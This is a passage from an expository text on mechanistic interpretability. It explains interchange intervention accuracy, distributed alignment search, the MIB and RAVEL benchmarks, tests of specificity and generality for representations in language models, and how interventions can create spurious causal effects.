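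In a trained network, nobody knows the translation in advance. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the most complete statement of the theory, derives it by running both systems on the same inputs. The translation maps the network's activations on each input to the value the variable has when the algorithm runs on that input. If two inputs give the same activations but different values of the variable, no translation is possible, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

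Large networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. Let $\mathcal N_{Z \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output on base $b$ when structure $Z$ has its value from source $s$, and let $\mathcal H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the algorithm's output when the matching variable $X$ has its value from $s$. Over a set $D$ of base and source pairs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

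$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf 1\big[\mathcal N_{Z \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. To compute it, one needs to know only what to swap. As *PLOT* (2026) points out, a recipe for swapping does not itself say which activation values stand for which values of the variable.

The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 pairs of base and source. Swapping $h_3$ and $h_4$ gives the predicted answer for all of them (100%). Swapping $g_4$ gives the predicted answer for 160 (62.5%), but a neuron with no effect at all would score 50%. This is because in half of the pairs the second pair of objects has the same relation in the source as in the base, so the algorithm predicts no change.

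If the base and the source are always the same input, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy, which cannot show what algorithm a network uses. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), some networks solved a puzzle about images of digits by reading the colour of the ink, which was never misleading in those images. They were 100% accurate on new images of the same kind, but the intended algorithm mispredicted the outcomes of 52% of the interventions on these networks.

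### Why single neurons are often the wrong place to look

The alignment above is easy to find because each neuron of the first layer deals with only one pair of objects. Training seldom produces such a tidy division. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true (1) or not. It has two hidden neurons:

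$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive $o$ means "true". The network gives the correct answer on all four inputs. The simplest algorithm for the task keeps a copy of each input and checks whether both are true, so $h_1$ might hold the copy of $x_1$ and $h_2$ the copy of $x_2$.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's copy of $x_1$ with the source's should make the answer "true". But combining the source's $h_1$ of 0.60 with the base's $h_2$ of 0.94 gives $o = -0.26$, or "false". The swap fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs.

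The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, the first coordinate is $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = x_1$ and the second is $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. Now $o = 0.08$, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The network does implement the algorithm, but along directions that don't line up with any single neuron.

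The same operation works in a space of any size. If the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors on the base and the source, the new vector is

$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

This replaces the base's component in the subspace with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

### Distributed alignment search

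In the example with two neurons, one can see the right rotation in the weights. For a real network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by a method they call *distributed alignment search*. They begin with random directions, perform swaps on many pairs of base and source, and compare the network's output each time with the output that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch,

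$$\min_R \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal N_{R \leftarrow s}(b),\ \mathcal H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the network's output probabilities and the predicted answer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and so does the algorithm. Only $R$ changes. A probe, by contrast, chooses its directions by how well they predict a property, whether or not swapping along them does anything.

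The experimenter still has to choose the layer, the position in the text and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that learns the number of directions as well.

The search optimises almost exactly what the score measures, so the score is only convincing on pairs that the search did not use. This matters more when the search has more free parameters. A rotation of $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, which is 120 for a layer of 16 neurons but about 295,000 for the 768 dimensions of BERT.

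Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the method to a network they had trained on the same-or-different task. Each object was a random vector, and the network answered correctly even for objects that were not in its training data. They compared three algorithms. One computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two relations. Another has a variable only for the relation in the first pair, and the third has a variable only for the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer to every input, so the researchers could not choose between them from the network's answers alone.

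In the first layer, swaps for the algorithm with both relations reached 100% accuracy. The best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%, and the groups closest to the learned directions reached 73%. Swaps for the algorithm with a variable for the first object's identity stayed near the 50% expected by chance. In the third layer, no subspace for the two relations did much better than chance, which makes sense if the network had already compared them by then.

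The published scores are for the pairs used in the search, although the researchers also set aside 19,200 pairs for testing. This makes little difference for this network, because a search with 120 parameters, or 496 in the larger of the two layer sizes they tried, could hardly have memorised 640,000 training swaps. The result is good evidence that ordinary training had produced the algorithm psychologists proposed, in a type of system that some of them had thought incapable of it.

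In their experiment with BERT, the model had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Some of the sentences contained a negation, which reverses the answer. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. In layer 9, swaps for both variables reached 100%, again on the pairs used in the search. But here the search had far more parameters than its 24,000 training examples, so memorisation is a real possibility.

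A follow-up test also changed what the result meant. The researchers found smaller subspaces within the subspace for word implication, each holding the identity of one word. Swapping these gave the predicted results 97% to 98% of the time. The larger subspace was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a stored conclusion that the first implies the second. Swapping the whole subspace would succeed either way, because copying both words also copies the relation between them. The same check on the same-or-different network found no trace of the first object's identity in the subspace for the first relation, with accuracies of 50% to 51%.

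### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied distributed alignment search to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. When the question adds no more than one full cycle, the model correctly answers 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. They found that the model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which might suggest that the model would instead move six steps round from August.

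They searched for subspaces at the last token of the question. If one of them holds the starting month, moving its value from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either the starting month, weekday or hour or the number to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer succeeded 100% of the time. The model evidently combines the two inputs in that MLP. These scores are from test pairs, but the researchers also used them to choose the size of each subspace, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

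Swaps between month questions cannot show whether the model moves around a circle or adds numbers, because both methods give the same month. The two methods should give different results when the source and the base are different tasks. If layer 18 produces an ordinary sum, then moving its value of 14 from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer "February".

It did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, the swap also succeeded at least 40% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 14% of the time for weekdays and 4% for hours, so this is strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but it leaves many swaps unexplained.

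They also moved values the other way, from month questions into sums. In more than 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and it never gave a month. The extra hundred may arise because month questions never involve the hundreds digit. March is the answer to a month question whether its sum is 3 or 15, but the two kinds of question produced different numbers after the swap, so layer 18 must have held more than a position on the circle of months.

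The swaps also helped locate some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, moving the value into an addition problem still revealed the right sum 63% of the time (for twenty months after October, the sum is 30). In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

Two further experiments are consistent with this account. Probes could find the circle of months at the word for the starting month, but at the end of the question they found a circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Removing 28 neurons from the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its total, lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The study covers one model and only questions that require addition, so the results may differ for other models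 or for questions about the month before.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Distributed alignment search is one of several methods for finding a variable's counterpart in a model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare these methods on equal terms. In one of its two tracks, researchers submit a location in a model and a way of dividing up the activation vectors there. The benchmark then measures how well the effects of swapping activations at that location match the predictions of a given algorithm. Final scores come from hidden test examples. The models have at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmark excludes inputs that a model gets wrong, so it does not test explanations of errors.

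Much of the effort goes into choosing sources for which competing hypotheses predict different answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give an example from the benchmark's multiple-choice task. The base question asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The second option is right, so the answer is "C". The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right, so the answer is "D". If a subspace holds the *position* of the right option, replacing its value with the one from the source should make the model answer "A", the fourth label in the base. If it holds the answer's label, the model should answer "D". If both questions had used the same labels, the two hypotheses would have predicted the same answer.

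The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions in this format. Each figure is the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over the layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the experimenter swaps | Position of the right option | Label of the right option |
|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 17 (28) |
| The whole activation vector | 47 (72) | 68 (100) |
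| Selected single coordinates | 69 (82) | 85 (100) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 74 (84) | 88 (99) |
| Directions from Muratore and Mathis's method | 80 (92) | 97 (100) |

Swapping the whole vector can give a perfect score for the label. At some layers, the vector at the end of the question already contains the model's answer, so the swap moves the answer too. The swap scores lower for position because it cannot move the position without moving the label, so only a method that separates the two can do well on both.

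Distributed alignment search had the best scores overall in the original comparison. This was expected, because it builds its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while the other methods only use those predictions to choose among ready-made directions or coordinates. It was more surprising that sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than single coordinates of the activation vector, since researchers train sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful units. The hardest variable was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, for which distributed alignment search reached only 65% in Llama's best layer.

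*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Only one team entered the track for variables. The team improved on earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear projections, though success is harder to interpret when the method can use very flexible maps.

Muratore and Mathis tried to reduce what the experimenter has to supply. Distributed alignment search needs a written algorithm that computes the right answer for every swap. Their method needs only a list of the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, such as "give the label at the source's position", and takes the rest from the model's output probabilities. Its lead in the table comes partly from more data and longer training, and with both held equal it performs about as well as distributed alignment search. It does worse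 on another of the benchmark's tasks, which involves separating a city's country, continent and language.

Their approach is most useful when the model is wrong. They trained a subspace in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on science questions without using the correct answers, then tested it on pairs in which the model answered the *source* question wrongly. Swapping this subspace made the model give the source's wrong answer for the base 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. A swap is supposed to transfer the model's own state, and the correct answer describes that state poorly on these questions.

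### What a score establishes

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all the variables of an algorithm means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. Few studies can claim this, because researchers usually test only a sample of input pairs, for one or two variables, at a place in the network they have chosen. A score of 100% in such a study means that the network gave the predicted output in every swap they tried. Other kinds of input might give different results.

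As Muratore and Mathis observe, the score depends only on the answer that the algorithm gives after a swap, so two algorithms that give the same answers get the same score, however different they are inside. In Llama, the 100% score for swaps of the resulting month fit a circle of months and ordinary addition equally well, until the researchers used sources from another task. BERT's perfect score for word implication had the same weakness. A perfect score also does not show whether other subspaces would do equally well, or whether the network normally uses the route by which the swap took effect.

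An intermediate score is hard to judge without knowing what an idle structure would score. In the benchmark's multiple-choice tasks, a random subspace scores 33% for the position of the right option, presumably because a third of the pairs have the right option in the same position, so the algorithm predicts no change for them. The 84% that distributed alignment search reached in the table is therefore about three quarters of the way from an idle structure's score to a perfect score.

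The average also doesn't show where the failures are. An algorithm that scores 84% might be exactly right for most kinds of question and wrong for the rest, or it might be slightly unreliable everywhere. In the first case, it correctly describes part of what the model does. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention a measure that takes the largest disagreement over all interventions instead of the average, which someone who needs a guarantee for every input could use.

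A correct algorithm can still get a middling score. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or too few directions, the search may have settled on a poor solution, or the network may hold the variable in a form that no flat subspace captures. Swapping $g_4$ in the same-or-different network scored 62.5%, although the network implements the algorithm exactly in the previous layer.

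## How specific and how general the connection must be

A structure that represents a noun's number should affect the outputs that depend on number and leave other outputs alone. This is hard to test because one activation vector carries many properties, and an intervention aimed at one of them can disturb the others. Harding gives an example in which BERT has to fill the gap in a sentence:

> The man with the children ___ at us.

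BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher thinks it does so because it represents the number of each noun and the sentence's parse (which words depend on which). She removes the information about number from the activations, and BERT then gives the two verbs about equal probability, as she predicted. But she has also scrambled the information about the parse without knowing it. BERT needs that information to identify which noun is the subject, so losing it would be enough to make the two verbs about equally probable. The result therefore does not show that BERT used the information about number.

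The problem here is that two contents share one vehicle (the same set of activations), which is different from the properties being correlated. Properties that vary independently across sentences can still share a vehicle, and properties that usually occur together can have separate ones.

### The ablate and control conditions

Harding puts what the researcher needed into two conditions on an intervention $a$. The *ablate condition* is the inequality from her test of use, $H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$: every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the target property $Z$ must be less certain after the intervention. The *control condition* protects another property $Y$. For every plausible probe $g_Y$,

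$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

This divergence compares the probe's predictions before and after the intervention, and it is zero if they are identical. Suppose a probe for the parse gave "man" a 90% probability of being the subject before the intervention. If it gives 88% afterward, the divergence is about 0.003 bits. If it gives 50%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits, and the researcher should not trust her result. A proper test of whether a network uses $Z$ needs an intervention that meets the ablate condition for $Z$ and the control condition for every other property.

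No experiment can fully meet this standard, because nobody can train every plausible probe or list every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. She also recommends controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the behaviour, and including more when in doubt, since an extra probe takes little work. Choosing the smallest change that satisfies the ablate condition helps avoid altering properties that nobody thought of. Even so, an intervention will rarely leave other properties in the same vector completely unchanged, so the evidence comes in degrees. If two properties were so closely correlated in training that no intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

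Elazar and colleagues repeatedly deleted probe directions, a method with no built-in protection for other properties. Suppose a probe for number reads the direction $(1, 0)$ and a probe for the parse reads $(0.6, 0.8)$. For the activation vector $(2, 1)$, the projection onto the parse direction is 2. Deleting the component along the number direction leaves $(0, 1)$, whose projection onto the parse direction is only 0.8. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions. The method also deletes more than the ablate condition requires, since any rise in the probe's uncertainty would satisfy it.

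Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure such side effects. They used BERT's vectors for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. After erasing a subspace for gender, they trained new probes to predict profession and gender from what was left, and called the profession probe's error rate *interference*. They compared a subspace taken from an ordinary classifier with one from LEACE, a method designed for erasure. Gender could be read equally well from either subspace, but erasing the classifier's subspace left a lot of gender information behind, while erasing the LEACE subspace left almost none. An intervention might therefore spare profession partly because it has not removed gender, so experimenters need to check that the same intervention both removes gender and preserves profession.

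### Side effects, consequences and causal specificity

Harding's conditions resemble requirements that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention must set $X$ regardless of its usual causes, affect $Y$ only through $X$, if at all, and be uncorrelated with other causes of $Y$. A drug that lowers blood pressure and also thins the blood fails this test. If patients who take it have fewer strokes, we cannot tell whether the lower pressure made the difference. Philosophers call such manipulations *fat-handed* because they change other possible causes of the outcome along with the intended one.

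The researcher's change to BERT was fat-handed, meaning that it affected more than its target, and the control condition is meant to exclude such changes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests that Woodward's criteria could help decide which interventions in machine learning should be interpreted causally, since an intervention may change more predictions than intended.

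Woodward's requirement rules out side effects of an intervention but allows consequences of the change it is meant to make. If a later layer of BERT worked out part of the parse from the nouns' grammatical number, changing a noun's number should change the parse in that layer, and this effect would be part of what number does in the network. Harding's control condition allows for this because it applies the probes to the vector the experimenter has just altered, not to later layers.

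In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, Woodward also distinguished ways a cause can be *specific*. A radio's on/off switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the dial is more specific because each of its many positions gives a different station. A cause can also be specific in the sense that it has only one kind of effect among those being considered.

The connection between a representation and the model's output must be both specific and general to some degree. If a subspace represents the country a city is in, giving it the values for Japan, Brazil and Kenya should produce three different answers, and none of those changes should affect what the model says about the city's age. Ablation alone tests only whether removing the structure changes the output. Interchange interventions can test whether different values change it in different ways, because each source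 input supplies a different value.

### What random controls leave open

The easiest check on specificity is to test whether the chosen intervention disturbs a probe for $Y$ more than a random intervention of the same size does. Harding recommends this comparison as a baseline for the control condition.

The comparison is fairer if the random structures resemble the chosen ones in other ways too. When Hoang and colleagues removed sets of sparse autoencoder features, they compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size whose features were active about as often and as strongly. Removing the chosen set lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, but the size of the difference varied widely. In one copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the chosen features and 98.3% after removing random ones. In a task that required following invented rules, accuracy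 was 17.9% after removing the chosen features and 92.1% after removing random ones.

Some experimenters compare removing a subspace with removing the directions along which activations vary most, which is a tougher test than removing a random subspace. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) concerns a subspace for how models express yes-or-no verdicts. Removing a random subspace of equal dimension left the measure of the models' judgement unchanged, but that is not very informative if activations barely extend into that random subspace. When the question was negated, removing the directions of greatest variation changed the measure by −0.087, while removing the verdict subspace changed it by +0.093. Deleting a large amount of variation therefore does not explain the verdict subspace's effect.

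Controls of this kind can rule out general damage, but they do little to rule out a closely related property. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines probes that read facts about places and historical figures from language models' activations. The activations share some structure with static word vectors, which give each name one fixed list of numbers. The probes depended on this shared structure, since removing it impaired them and removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference. But the random control could not show what information the structure carried. When the researchers removed everything they could predict from a place's country or a figure's century, the probes lost nearly all their accuracy. The researchers concluded that the shared structure mostly recorded country or century, plus some of the finer ordering of places within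 a country.

### Unrelated tasks and double dissociation

To exclude a particular alternative explanation, an experimenter has to test for it specifically. After removing grammatical number from BERT's activations, she could check whether BERT still chooses the right tense. If it does, the removal didn't cause damage severe enough to affect tense. Milder damage is still possible, because tense may be the easier task, and mild damage often harms a hard task while leaving an easy one intact.

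Neuropsychologists face this problem with brain injuries. If a patient speaks haltingly but understands speech well, speaking may just be harder than understanding. If another patient speaks fluently but understands little, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*. In a network, it occurs when removing structure $A$ impairs one task but not another, and removing structure $B$ does the reverse.

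Zhao's experiments on harmful requests showed only half of this pattern. Adding the refusal direction changed whether the models refused but generally not whether they judged a request harmful, while adding the harmfulness direction changed both.

Steering can provide a similar test. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) reports directions that make a model's answers draw on the culture of a particular country. At the best strength, the Nigeria direction produced Nigerian content in 89% of answers, compared with 8% for random directions. The Ghana direction also outperformed random directions at every positive strength tested. But at a strength of 30, it produced Nigerian content (39.1%) about as often as Ghanaian content (38.6%).

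At a strength of 50, each direction produced content about its own country more often than about the other, but the Ghana direction gave Nigerian content in 15.0% of answers and the Nigeria direction gave Ghanaian content in 10.5%. Someone who had compared the Ghana direction only with random ones at a strength of 30 could have concluded that it represented Ghana, but "West Africa" would have fitted the evidence at least as well. The overlap may come from cultural content the countries share, but the experiment does not establish its cause.

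### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic test of whether a structure affects one property and not others. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The 3,552 cities, for example, have country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose someone proposes that a subspace represents a city's continent. To test this, they run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", record the subspace's value at the last token of "Tokyo", and copy it to the last token of "Paris" in several prompts. If the subspace holds only the continent, the answers should change as in the third column. Replacing the whole vector would ideally transfer every attribute.

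| Prompt | Normal answer | After swapping only the continent | After swapping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Paris is in the country of | France | France | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |

Let $b_A$ be a base prompt that asks about attribute $A$, and let $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{source}}$ be the correct values for the two cities. With $k$ attributes in all, the two scores for a subspace $F$ are

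$$\mathrm{Cause} = \mathbb E\,\mathbf 1\big[\mathcal N_{F\leftarrow s}(b_A) = A_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A' \neq A}\mathbb E\,\mathbf 1\big[\mathcal N_{F\leftarrow s}(b_{A'}) = A'_{\text{base}}\big]$$

Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. Iso, short for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of Cause and Iso. For example, swapping a subspace might change the continent as intended in 80% of cases and preserve the language in 90%, the country in 70% and the timezone in 50%. If those three were the only other attributes, Iso would be 70% and the overall score 75%.

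A subspace that did nothing would score about 50%, with an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near zero. The original results look modest against that baseline. The table gives the overall scores, in per cent, for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities absent from its training data and, separately, on new prompts.

| What the experimenter swaps | New entities | New prompts |
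|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, trained for both Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary distributed alignment search looks only for directions that change the target. Training for isolation as well made the largest difference on new prompts. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause scores and lowered Iso scores, so swapping more of the vector is an easy way to get a high Cause score alone.

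Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, later obtained the best results up to that time on a larger Llama model, using a second network to choose which token positions and directions to swap. More recently, Muratore and Mathis compared their method with the scores that Mueller and colleagues had published for three city attributes. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

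| What the experimenter swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Directions from Muratore and Mathis's method | 77 | 63 | 67 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the model, the attributes and the scoring differ. In half of the test pairs, the question is about the attribute that the swap should change, so a subspace whose swap has no effect gets the other half right. It also gets some of the first half right, because two cities sometimes have the same value, presumably most often for continent. The best method covers a little over half of the distance from the random score to 100% for continent, but only about a quarter for country. Linear subspaces at one position in one layer therefore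 still separate these attributes poorly.

Huang and colleagues could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that used labelled data failed on the same two pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model rather than in any one method.

The country and language result has two possible explanations. The attributes may share a vehicle, so that swapping one also swaps the other, or later layers may infer the language partly from the country. In the second case, a model that now places Paris in Japan should be more likely to answer "Japanese". RAVEL counts both cases as failures because it scores only the final answer. Applying Harding's control condition at the point of the swap could help distinguish them. If a probe for language still outputs "French" there but the model answers "Japanese", the change in language is more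 likely to be a consequence of the new country than a side effect of the swap. Joint changes in latitude and longitude are harder to explain as consequences, since neither determines the other.

The Iso score also depends on which attributes the experimenter chooses to protect. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trained a subspace for a city's language to leave answers about continent and timezone unchanged. This requirement is easier to meet than one that also protects the country.

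### One task or many

A connection can also be too specific. A structure might affect only one output because it belongs to one narrow habit, such as putting "are" after "keys". With his map of Toronto in mind, Yetman objects that Harding's criteria tie each representation to a single task. He does not see this as a serious fault in a practical test, since every experiment must use some task, but he thinks a general account of representation should avoid it.

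One way to meet the objection is to find the structure in one task and test it, unchanged, in another. Success on the second task supports the claim that the structure represents the property beyond the first task. Training a new subspace for each task would not support that claim, because each task could have its own structure for the same property.

Muratore and Mathis ran such a test with multiple-choice questions in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained subspaces for the position of the right option on questions whose options were labeled with capital letters, then changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both source and base, swapping any of the trained subspaces produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, compared with 33% for a random subspace. With digits in the source and capital letters in the base, the trained subspaces produced the predicted answer in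 92% to 96% of swaps.

In the opposite direction, it fell to between 45% and 49%, although the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace evidently picks up the position whatever labels the source uses, but the model does not rely on it alone when the base uses digits. On the evidence so far, the subspace is a general record of position that the network uses more for some questions than for others, a difference that a test with only capital letters would have missed.

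### A common cause for a family of responses

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies made generality a requirement in his account of tacit knowledge. On this account, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes a structure that guides the system's behaviour, even though the rule is not written down anywhere inside it. Budding applies the account to language models. Suppose a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" and many similar prompts with "Paris". Davies's account requires some mechanism in the network to serve as "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". A network that had memorised each prompt with its answer would behave identically on those prompts but have no such factor.

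Interventions can distinguish the two cases. Changing a common factor should change the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised pair should affect only that pair. Budding adds that the change should not affect answers about other landmarks. She therefore looks for both *generalisation* across related prompts and *specificity*, meaning that unrelated prompts are unaffected.

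Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. He required every input of a given type to share a property that sends it through the common mechanism. But in a network with distributed representation, the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have nearby vectors. Directions make this reply more concrete, because two activation vectors can differ in many ways and still have the same projection onto one direction.

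Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, an early open language model. They replaced a stored association in one middle-layer MLP and found that the new fact usually carried over to paraphrases, with relatively little effect on unrelated facts. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that you pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

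Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The scores for generalisation and specificity were high but not perfect, and later work found that edits in other layers succeeded about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact. Davies also did not require a common factor to have a statable meaning, so finding one shows that a family of responses has a shared cause, but not what that cause represents.

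### Broad effects and indiscriminate ones

An experimenter who tests a structure on many tasks may find that it affects most of them. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active in nearly all examples of a task, and some of the same features turned up in several tasks. With one type of autoencoder, they selected a total of ten features for a copying task and a task with arbitrary labels, and four of the ten were selected for both. None of the features from the prompt-based tasks were among the thousands selected for a task about which countries cities are in. The overlap might reflect an operation that the prompt-based tasks share, such as looking up something earlier in the text. But features that are active almost everywhere would also recur, whatever they did. Removing the chosen features did more harm than removing matched random sets of equally active ones, which is some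 evidence that the chosen features are not merely important in general.

A stronger test checks different predictions on different tasks. Suppose an experimenter changes the value of a candidate direction at the word "key" from singular to plural. The table shows what she should expect on each task if the direction represents number, if it only makes the word "are" more likely, and if changing it only causes damage.

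| Prompt | Represents number | Promotes "are" | Causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet ___ | "are" instead of "is" | "are" instead of "is" | Various errors |
| She picked up the key and polished ___ | "them" instead of "it" | No change | Various errors |
| I found the key, and I ___ happy | No change | "are" instead of "am" | Various errors |

Only the other two prompts can distinguish representing number from promoting "are". The second requires a different word to express the same content, and in the third, the verb does not depend on the key. Researchers who tested only verb agreement could not tell the two apart, even with thousands of sentences.

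The number of outputs that change is a poor measure of how specific a structure's effect is. A structure that represents the language of a text, for example, should affect almost every word. Switching it from English to French would have a specific effect if the model then produced the same content in French, but not if the topic and the facts changed too.

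## Interventions that create the connection they seem to find

An interchange intervention can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use the swapped structure in that way, because the intervention itself can create the connection. The swap can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and later layers may respond to that state through a pathway that is otherwise never active.

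### A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs differ along that direction and the later layers respond to movement along it. A direction can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Suppose $u$ separates the inputs but no later layer reads it, so it is *disconnected*. Suppose $w$ has the same value on both inputs but would change the output if something moved the activations along it, so it is *dormant*. Swapping along either one alone does nothing. Now take the direction halfway between them:

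$$v = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt 2}$$

The inputs differ along $v$ because they differ along $u$. A swap along $v$ therefore moves the base's activations partly along $w$. The network ignores the difference along $u$ but responds to the movement along $w$.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. On input $x$ the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, so the network returns $x$. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Replacing the base's value for the third unit with the source's changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as expected if that unit carries the signal. Making the same swap along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But 4 of the 5 comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every input without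 intervention.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The attention heads that copy the right name depend on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after that layer, using distributed alignment search, which learns directions by trying out swaps. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it are disconnected from its output.

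The table shows the effect of swapping values between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A fall of 100% means the model, on average, no longer preferred the right name.

| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
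| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

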